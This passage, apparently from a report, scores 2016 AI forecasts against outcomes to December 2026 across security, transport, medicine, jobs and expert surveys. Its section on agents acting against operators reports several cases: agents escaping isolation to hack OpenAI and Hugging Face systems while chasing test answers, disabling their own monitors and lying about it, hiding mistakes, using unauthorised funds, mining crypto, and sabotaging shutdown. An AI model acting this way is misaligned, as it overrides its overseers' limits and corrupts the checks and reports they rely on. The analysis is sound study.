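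Parts of the second story have happened. For a 2024 report, Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from China and Hong Kong who were studying in Europe and North America. Some said officials had threatened their families at home because of their activities abroad. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users, apparently in China, were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries. Neither case shows an AI system cutting a student off from friends. Criminals have used Claude to analyse stolen records and set extortion demands, but no clear case matches the programmer on the train.

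### The wrong user

Islamic State armed hobby drones years before most armies took them seriously. But states were first with technologies that required money, testing and large amounts of data, such as guidance that works despite jamming, coordinated drones, and software that generates thousands of suggested targets.

The criticism applies mainly to the London ranking and the physical attacks in *Malicious Use*. The Arizona contributors wrote mostly about armies. *Malicious Use* gave governments the leading role in surveillance and said that armies and police would keep their advantages in money and technology. Its emphasis on terrorists was probably due partly to its timing, since Islamic State was at its most active in the West when the Oxford group met. The organisers had also invited specialists in counterterrorism. The London group was looking for crimes, so it was less likely to consider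 what governments do lawfully or in war.

Terrorist use may also just come later than predicted. Brundage and colleagues argued that software spreads faster than hardware, and thousands of people in Ukraine and Russia now know how to build a drone that finds its own way to a target. If that knowledge reaches terrorist groups in the next few years, the danger the exercises predicted will have been real, even though they got the order of events wrong.

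### Verdicts

These verdicts are again judgements, and only the capability claims in *Malicious Use* were due by February 2023.

| Claim | Type | Exercise | At its horizon | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists deliver explosives with commercial drones | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; already happening in 2017 | Happened, mostly without AI |
| AI gives unskilled people high-skill ways to attack | Capability | Malicious Use | Did not happen by the horizon | Happened in part; attackers consulted chatbots, benefit unclear |
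| One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; no clear case | Still open |
| Swarms coordinate attacks at machine speed | Capability | Malicious Use | Happened in part; reported in Gaza | Happened in part; small groups of drones |
| Weapons complete attacks without a link to the attacker | Capability | Malicious Use | Happened in part; reported in Libya | Happened |
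| An assassin uses a service robot | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; no clear case | Still open |
| Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | Use | London | Due about 2034 | Still open; no clear case |
| Time pressure pushes people out of military decisions | Consequence | Arizona | Due by 2042 | Happened in part; people approve, with little time to check |
| A false signal starts a large war | Consequence | Arizona | Due by 2042 | Still open; one reported near miss |
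| AI weakens nuclear deterrence | Consequence | RAND (outside the seven) | Due by 2040 | Still open |
| States use automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; happened | Happened |
| Police detain people because an algorithm flagged them | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; already happening in 2017 | Happened |
| Criminals use AI surveillance to coerce employees | Use | Threatcasting West | Due 2027 | Still open; extortion so far relies on stolen data |
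| China uses AI to control its citizens abroad | Use | Threatcasting West | Due 2027 | Happened in part; threats documented, AI's role unclear |

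## Self-driving cars, jobs and public services

The first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asked how AI would change a typical North American city by 2030, leaving out military uses. That date is still at least three years away, but so far the panel looks too optimistic about self-driving cars, mostly right about medicine and employment, and wrong about how developers would build AI. The section on low-resource communities, one of the eight domains the panel covered, consists mainly of suggestions for useful projects, so it contains few predictions to check.

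### Self-driving cars

The panel wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace". It expected cars to drive better than people, and city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work as a result. Its boldest prediction, in the overview, was that by 2030 self-driving vehicles would reshape cities "as traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete".

The project behind Google's self-driving cars, one of the panel's main examples, became a separate company called Waymo in December 2016. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in 15 American cities and provided 15 million rides in 2025, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Uber had self-driving cars on its app in seven cities by August 2026 and aimed for up to 15 by the end of the year, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*.

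Whether that counts as commonplace depends on the city. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In September, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California, or roughly one for every 110 Californians, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. People in San Francisco see driverless cars every day, but the panel was describing a typical city, and most of the 390 or so metropolitan areas in the United States still have none.

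Traffic jams show no sign of disappearing. INRIX, a company that sells traffic data, estimated that the average American driver lost 43 hours to congestion in 2024. Robotaxis could make congestion worse. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. At that rate, a Waymo car drives about 1.9 miles, or 1 / (1 − 0.479), for each mile it carries a passenger, while someone driving their own car to work drives only one. Some of the empty driving may be temporary, because Waymo was adding cars and preparing to enter new areas. The share had been 41.1% a quarter earlier.

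The panel warned in its transport chapter that empty vehicles and longer journeys might increase total miles driven, but it left this doubt out of the overview. The overview's forecast is therefore much bolder than the chapter supports.

The panel also expected safe, reliable hardware to be the main difficulty, and thought software would soon outperform people at the sensing that driving requires. Waymo's cars do seem to crash less often than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. But the cars still struggle with unusual situations. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California barred them from its freeways on 11 November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones, and Waymo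 then paused freeway rides in every market. Waymo's remote staff also had to help cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides.

The panel was right that accidents involving self-driving cars would attract more attention than those caused by people. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The driverless car then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

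### Robots and delivery drones

The panel was much more cautious about robots in the home. Its members expected technical limits and high costs to confine them to narrow uses for the foreseeable future, and vacuum cleaners are still by far the most common kind. The panel also suggested that research on robot arms might reach the home "perhaps around 2025". In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a $2,600 vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that picks up socks. The date was accurate, but reviewers found the arm unreliable, so the prediction came true only in part.

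Robots and drones now deliver packages, as the panel expected. Starship, whose small wheeled robots carry food across university campuses and towns, had made about nine million deliveries by October 2025. The drone company Zipline passed two million in January 2026, nearly ten years after it began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda. Both totals cover several countries, while carriers in the United States alone handle more than 20 billion parcels a year, so ground robots and drones still make only a very small share of deliveries.

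### Medicine

The panel wrote that the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology", but that software would help sort scans and provide a second check. This closely matches a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues described in 2023. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, software scored each scan for risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest ones while one read the rest. Radiologists detected slightly more cancers in the group with AI and had 44% less reading to do.

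That forecast was better than Geoffrey Hinton's more famous one from the same autumn. In November 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

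Software that predicts which patients will become ill has a more mixed record. The panel had complained that doctors routinely dismissed annoying pop-ups from their record systems. In 2021 Wong and colleagues used more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan to test a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

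The panel also hoped for assistants that could hold a free-form conversation with doctors. Language models have made part of this possible. Many doctors now use programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. This saves typing, but the doctors still make the diagnosis.

### Schools

The panel expected AI tutors to spread in classrooms and homes by 2030 without replacing teachers. It thought schools had been slow to adopt them because they lacked money and solid evidence that the tutors worked. Students started using AI without waiting for either. In a Pew survey in autumn 2024, 26% of American teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of a year earlier. The panel's chapter on education covered automated essay grading but did not discuss software that writes essays.

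The evidence on whether tutors work is still mixed. Three randomised trials from 2026 point in different directions:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of lessons led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those from the same software without an AI tutor |
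| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and the loss at the American university would move one from the 50th to about the 36th. Students in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so that trial is better evidence about getting students to use it than about how well it teaches. The panel had made its forecast conditional on combining AI with face-to-face teaching, and the best result did come from lessons led by teachers. But the trials differed in country, age group and product, and Google was testing its own tutor, so the better result can't be attributed to the teachers with confidence.

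### Police and recruiters

The panel predicted that by 2030 the typical city would "rely heavily" on AI for public safety, including cameras that spot suspicious events, drones and predictive policing. Several large cities have instead reduced their use of predictive policing, as the failed programmes in Los Angeles and Chicago show. But police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones ahead of officers to emergency calls since 2018, and many other departments have copied them. Some officers also use language models to draft reports from body-camera audio, a use the panel did not mention in its chapter on public safety.

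The panel warned that predictive tools could lead police to target innocent people, but hoped that good ones would reduce human bias. The warning has proved more accurate than the hope. In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. In several cases officers had skipped basic checks, such as looking for an alibi.

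Employers have had similar trouble. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program because it marked down CVs that included the word "women's". Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three language models on more than 500 real CVs, changing only the names, and found that the models preferred names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons.

That experiment supports another of the panel's arguments, that programs are easier to audit than people. Wilson and Caliskan could run millions of comparisons, far too many for a human recruiter. But an auditor needs access to the program. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him, had to sue the company to find out how it screens applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40, but did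 not rule on whether the software discriminates.

### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

The panel thought that AI was poised to replace taxi and truck drivers, but that in most fields it would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. Other studies from those years produced more alarming numbers, but many of these were not forecasts of job losses.

In December 2016 the Obama White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. It cited estimates that between 9% and 47% of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. The estimates differ largely because the researchers counted different things. For the higher figure, Frey and Osborne (2013) had experts judge whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. For the lower figure, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks that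 individual workers reported. They found that people in occupations rated as high-risk often spent part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers. Both figures describe what machines could do, without allowing for what the machines would cost or the new jobs they might create.

The White House economists also estimated that self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs, but did not say by when. The number of heavy-truck drivers has since grown, from about 1.7 million in 2016 to just over two million in 2023.

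In 2018 the accounting firm PwC put dates on its estimates, in a study of 29 countries called *Will robots really steal our jobs?* It described three waves of automation:

- By the early 2020s, software would handle simple calculations and structured data, putting 3% of jobs at high risk.
- By the late 2020s, it would take on more clerical work, and the share would rise to about 20%.
- By the mid-2030s, machines would manage physical work in changing surroundings, such as driving, and the share would reach about 30%.

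PwC warned that cost and regulation might keep people in many of these jobs, so low unemployment does not prove it wrong.

The research company Forrester predicted in 2016 that robots would eliminate 6% of American jobs by 2021, starting with customer service. This did not happen, and the country had about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2021, slightly more than in 2016.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). It had been 4.7% when the White House report came out. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Goldman also estimates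 that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend suggested.

The layoff count could be too high or too low. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people whom companies never hired. Young workers may be the first affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers. Brynjolfsson had been a member of the AI100 panel. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the whole labour market in 2025. Both findings can be right, because recent graduates are a small share of all workers.

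The White House economists were less accurate about which workers would be affected. They expected automation to put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, but only 4% of those paying more than $40. Goldman now sees AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, several of which pay well.

### Verdicts by domain

These verdicts are judgements. The AI100 claims are due by 2030 unless the table gives another date.

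| Domain | Claim | Type | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles are "soon" commonplace | Scale | Happened in part; common in a few cities |
| Transport | Traffic jams and parking problems become obsolete | Consequence | Still open; looks overstated |
| Home robots | They stay limited to narrow uses | Scale | Still open; right so far |
| Home robots | Robot arms are usable at home around 2025 | Capability | Happened in part |
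| Healthcare | Software helps sort and check scans | Use | Happened |
| Healthcare | Radiology is not fully automated | Capability | Still open; right so far |
| Education | AI tutors spread without replacing teachers | Use | Happened in part; use is growing, benefits uncertain |
| Policing | The typical city relies heavily on AI | Scale | Still open |
| Employment | AI replaces tasks rather than jobs in the near term | Consequence | Happened |
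| Employment | AI replaces taxi and truck drivers | Consequence | Still open; few jobs lost so far |
| Employment | Robots eliminate 6% of American jobs by 2021 (Forrester) | Consequence | Did not happen by the horizon |
| Entertainment | People talk to machines in increasingly human-like dialogue | Capability | Happened |
| All | AI advances gradually, without sudden jumps | Capability | Still open on the date, but already contradicted |

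### Machines too early, language too late?

Experts in 2016 expected physical automation too soon, but mainly in the case of cars. The AI100 panel was cautious about home robots, expected hospital delivery robots to need human help, and doubted that passenger drones would be common by 2030. PwC was cautious even about driving, which it put in its last wave of automation.

The panel seems to have assumed that each field would keep progressing at its recent pace. Self-driving cars had failed a desert race in 2004 but were driving on city streets eight years later, which the panel called "speedy and surprising" progress. It called the growth in uses for home robots "disappointingly slow". The assumption worked well for robot vacuum cleaners but badly for cars, because rare situations on the road have taken much longer to solve than common ones.

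The second half of the pattern is too harsh on the panel. It expected better translation, computer tutors, conversational assistants for doctors, and tools that would make it easy for amateurs to compose music. All of these exist. It did not expect one system to do them all. Its members wrote that each application needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", which was a fair description of 2016, and they expected growth in similarly specialised products. They also thought AI would improve step by step rather than produce a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue". ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release. The research behind it had been more gradual, but few people outside the field had noticed.

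In mid-2016 this was an understandable mistake, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not appear until the following year. It was harder to excuse by December 2018. By then, OpenAI and Google had each released a language model that could learn many different tasks after the same initial training, but Grosz and Stone still wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". Their example was that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms. Google has since adapted its Gemini models to plan routes for a research version of a self-driving car and to control robot arms that fold paper. Developers no longer have to start from scratch for each job, though neither system shows that a single model can do both reliably.

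## AI systems acting against their operators' intentions

Developers now use general-purpose language models as agents, which receive a goal, choose their own steps and can work for days. Some of these agents have broken their operators' rules. The AI100 panel did not expect such trouble soon. Its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence report found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and said that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to in the near future.

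Horvitz (2016) repeated both judgements in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from that December. The slides also show that the study's framing memo listed "Loss of control of AI systems" among 18 topics. Two months later Horvitz was in Arizona, where participants discussed a program that takes over its owner's computers. The two groups did not quite contradict each other, because the panel discussed the near future, while the Arizona organisers had asked for worst cases up to 25 years away.

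### The data-centre scheduler

In the Origins Project handout, a large technology company wants to run its customers' computing tasks faster, so it installs a scheduler, a program that decides which machine runs each task. The scheduler learns by trial and error, and it scores higher when tasks finish sooner, especially urgent ones. It does well in tests on a few dedicated machines.

A few months later the scheduler runs short of memory, so an engineer changes a setting that lets it run on any machine in the network. It can now assign computing power to itself. More power improves its score, so it starts more and more tasks of its own at very high priority. The engineers submit a task to shut it down, but the scheduler never assigns that task to a machine. Staff have to switch off every server by hand. The contributors labelled this last step a "stretch".

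Nobody in the story is malicious. The story is based on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Orthogonality is the idea that a system's goal can't be inferred from its ability, so a very capable system could have a trivial goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding interruption, are useful for many different goals. A system would have reason to take those steps even if its designers never mentioned them.

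A made-up example shows how this could apply to the scheduler. Suppose 10,000 equally urgent tasks are waiting, and a shutdown would delay each by an hour. Obeying the shutdown command adds 10,000 task-hours of delay, while leaving the command in the queue for an hour adds only one task-hour. A program that could predict this, and whose score depended only on delay, would leave the command in the queue.

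Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had already described how such accidents could happen in ordinary machine learning. Theirs was a research agenda, so it is not one of the seven exercises, but Dario Amodei sat on the Arizona blue team for the scheduler. They listed five kinds of failure and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
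- **Reward hacking:** it earns points when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Limited oversight:** people cannot check everything it does, so it learns from feedback that misses mistakes.
- **Unsafe exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Changed conditions:** habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case on public record began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, got online, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

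OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies cheating as a main cause, because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. METR (2026), a research group that investigated the incident with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, 700 of which took part in the attack.

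Much of this effort was pointless. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but some had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's own version did not do.

The agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers and obtained some private data from Hugging Face. Their traffic had earlier caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but security staff did not realise how much this mattered.

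### Other cases, and how common they are

In September OpenAI began publishing cases of AI misbehaviour under a voluntary scheme. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in training that left notes telling its future self to feel no obligation to be "subservient". This happened 27 times. Another model left itself instructions to conceal mistakes.

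*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports 19 published cases by 16 October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, which is the oversight problem from *Concrete Problems*. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. OpenAI learnt of many of the cases months after they happened.

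In two October cases, agents disabled their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off security alerts because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages. Another removed a monitor to make a program match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which agents continue a task after they should have stopped, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off.

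The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a commercial model that deleted customers' files and whole databases without their consent. This is an example of the side-effects problem, although its details may be unreliable because software wrote the entry from news reports.

These cases show that misbehaviour happens, but not how often, because the developer chose what to publish. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) directly tested each model in 168 runs for the behaviour that the Arizona contributors feared, including resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. Models did break instructions in these ways under realistic conditions, but relatively rarely, and not necessarily as part of a plan against people.

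Rates for single agents may understate the problem, because agents can influence each other to misbehave. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one cause of the Hugging Face incident. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised step until another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. But some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join in.

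### How close the scheduler story came

The Arizona contributors were right about the basic mechanism, in which a system with an ordinary objective finds that it can do better by getting past limits its engineers set. The handout listed gaining unauthorised privileges as one way a system might do this. OpenAI's agents also pooled the computing power of test runs that were meant to be separate, much as the scheduler sought more machines.

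The behaviour of an agent from a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba is a closer match to the story. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes how the agent, without being prompted, diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency. The reason for the behaviour matches less well, because the scheduler took machines to improve its score, whereas the mining did nothing for the agent's task.

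Other details were wrong. The contributors imagined a specialised program that passed its tests and failed after months of use. OpenAI's general-purpose models behaved worst during testing. OpenAI found that the software and instructions provided to its ChatGPT customers could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. No single change of settings set off the incident. The contributors also described one system in their story, although elsewhere in the handout they mentioned coalitions of systems that communicate with each other.

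No company is known to have lost control of its data centres the way the story describes. The scheduler's engineers saw the problem but could not stop it. OpenAI was able to stop its runs, although it took about seven weeks to notice the problem. AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

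### Does this confirm the older theory?

Sceptics can explain nearly all of these events without any general drive for power. The agents were trying to pass tests that people had given them. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks training had probably rewarded cheating that the scoring program did not detect. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the Hugging Face case if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model forming malicious goals.

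*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* describes a more specific alternative, that models do whatever they believe the grader rewards. This explains why agents with the right answer kept going, since they thought the grader would reject it. Satter (2026) reports in *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* that the agents targeted automated graders and that OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", which this alternative would also explain. A system trying to protect itself from shutdown would have more reason to deceive the people who could shut it down.

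The reply is that the theory only requires a system to find that getting past a limit helps with its task, not to be malicious or love power. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes another model that OpenAI had trained to keep working for long periods without giving up. It persisted even when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. In the Hugging Face case, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group, which goes beyond satisfying a grader. But passwords and access are also normal tools of hacking, which the test was about, so the same behaviour in agents doing something unrelated, such as bookkeeping, would be stronger confirmation.

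The gap between these incidents and a threat to humanity is much larger. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the theory, in which AI systems seek enough power to disempower humanity, and that neither the informal nor the mathematical arguments establish it. The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simplified version, an agent can either be switched off or stay on and reach any of nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to serve its goal best, being switched off is best in only one case in ten. But developers do not choose goals at random, and an agent whose goal is better served by staying on does not necessarily seek control over people.

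*Institutional AI* (2026), written before the Hugging Face incident, cites a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking. It suggests that systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. That may be true, but the same explanation could be given for any lack of evidence unless its supporters say how capable a system must be for its good behaviour to count against the theory.

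On balance, the events support a modest version of the theory. Agents trained to finish tasks will sometimes take access, information or computing power that their operators have denied them, if it seems to help. Except for its last step, the scheduler story depends on little more than this. The AI100 panel was right that no threat to humankind was imminent in 2016, and the Hugging Face agents got their original goal from OpenAI. But the panel also gave the lack of machines with lasting goals as a reason for calm. That was weak reassurance, because agents did real damage with goals that came from others and lasted a few days.

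### AI-consult

The Arizona contributors also described a loss of control in which nothing malfunctions. In their scenario, a medical adviser called AI-consult starts as a device that listens to appointments and advises the doctor. Insurers promote it because it saves money. By 2030 it chooses treatments far better than doctors do and has legal access to nearly all data about patients and doctors. When some patients die because of its decisions, courts rule that the benefits to humanity outweigh the risks to individuals. By 2040 it is changing patients' habits and beliefs. By 2050 people no longer control the systems that govern their healthcare and way of life, although most live longer and happier lives. There also seem to be fewer disabled people than expected, and hardly anyone can find out why.

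Many doctors now use note-taking programs that partly fulfill the first stage. Patients have adopted AI faster than doctors and often use it without visiting one. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health.

Heavy use does not mean the advice works as well as it does in the story. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system solved about 86% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for doctors working without colleagues or reference works. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical problems. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources such as search engines. Those models are now old, but the study shows why a model's own score can be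 a poor guide to how much it helps patients.

The contributors also asked how people would keep their skills, and there is early evidence that this is a real problem. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

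The law has mostly moved in the opposite direction from the story. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, rather than software alone, to decide whether an insurer may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Utah has been more permissive. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions. Neither state has come close to giving an AI system control over a patient's treatment.

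For now, insurers' software may be a greater danger to patients than a persuasive adviser. In 2023 families sued UnitedHealth, alleging it had used an inaccurate algorithm to cut off care for elderly patients. The company denied that the program made coverage decisions. The contributors expected insurers to push AI into medicine to save money but imagined patients would benefit.

The contributors expected the same pattern outside medicine. They imagined programs that would advise chief executives, serve as company lawyers and argue with other people on their owners' behalf, and they asked how anyone could be sure whose interests such a program served.

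In the AI-consult story, people hand tasks to the system one at a time, each time because it does the task better than they do, and they never vote to put a machine in charge. Figures on how many people use AI would not measure such a change, because it depends on whether people can still check or refuse the advice. Patients can still refuse it, but doctors who find fewer growths when working without AI may also be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

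### Verdicts

These verdicts are matters of judgement. The Arizona stories were scenarios, so their dates are a rough guide to when each step was supposed to be possible.

| Claim | Type | Exercise | Horizon | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not an imminent threat to humankind | Consequence | AI100 | No date; "imminent" in 2016 | Happened; no such threat followed in the next few years |
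| Machines with lasting goals of their own do not appear soon | Capability | AI100 | No date; "near future" | Happened, though agents now pursue assigned goals for days |
| A system gets past limits its engineers set in order to do its task better | Capability | Arizona | 2042 | Happened |
| A system takes ever more computing power | Capability | Arizona | 2042 | Happened in part; agents pooled or diverted it |
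| A system blocks its own shutdown | Capability | Arizona | 2042 | Happened in part; only in experiments |
| A company loses control of its data centres | Consequence | Arizona | 2042 | Still open; not reached |
| AI chooses treatments far better than doctors | Capability | Arizona | 2030 | Still open; strong results on diagnosis |
| The law guarantees AI access to patients' and doctors' data | Consequence | Arizona | 2030 | Still open; no sign of it |
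| Medical AI changes patients' habits and beliefs | Consequence | Arizona | 2040 | Still open |
| People no longer control the systems that run their healthcare | Consequence | Arizona | 2050 | Still open; not reached |

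## When experts expected AI to reach its milestones

Of the seven exercises, only Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers put probabilities on its dates, so it is the best test of whether experts knew how fast AI would improve. Ten years later, the respondents look about right on the overall pace but wrong on the order of the milestones. Mathematics and many language tasks came sooner than they expected, while household robots and some computer games have taken longer.

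### Who answered, and what they said

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views about it might have been keener to reply. Respondents were similar to non-respondents in seniority, citations and gender, though their opinions could still have differed.

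The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent saw an even chance of this within 40 years, or by 2056, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). But the organisers asked only some respondents when the chance would reach 50%. They asked others how likely it was within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked about particular jobs first and then about all jobs, the even-chance date moved to 90 years away, although machines that can do every task can also do every job. The 2056 date therefore depends heavily on the wording. For their paper, Grace and colleagues combined both ways of asking about tasks, which gave 2061.

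The survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, from playing Angry Birds to writing a bestseller. Each respondent considered four of them.

### Levermore's score

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore scored the answers of respondents who had named the years by which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that a laboratory could do the task within a year, so he checked only the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

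He rounded the probabilities down. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10%. This leaves only three probabilities, so his score is easy to reproduce:

| Chance by the cut-off | Tasks | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (or less, rounded up) | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

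The Brier score is 0.21 (6.80 divided by 32). Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers challenged them. The entire difference came from the verdict on whether AI could explain its moves in a game.

He then tested whether later or earlier forecasts would have scored better. If respondents had expected everything 1.5 times later, they would have scored 0.26 (he also gives 0.27), and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. Using finer probabilities, he estimated that they had expected about nine tasks to be done by then. He judged that ten had been, so the overall pace they expected was about right.

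The evidence that the experts knew which tasks would come first is weaker. Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks once and got a score of 0.31, but on his figures the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Giving every task the same 30% chance would have scored 0.215, almost as good as the survey, though choosing 30% would have required knowing the overall pace.

Levermore's rounding also made the respondents seem to expect slower progress than they did. He warns that some verdicts were subjective, that he wrote the post quickly, and that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

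About 70% of the total error came from the six tasks that AI achieved despite being rated only 10% likely to. Five of these involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The four tasks rated 50% likely that AI had not achieved were folding laundry and playing three kinds of game.

### The milestones since 2023

Levermore counted 22 tasks as unfulfilled. The table gives new verdicts on 13 of them, and these verdicts are matters of judgement. The other nine, such as learning a language from subtitled films, remain open, mostly because no public test matches their wording. The dates come from the same answers that Levermore scored.

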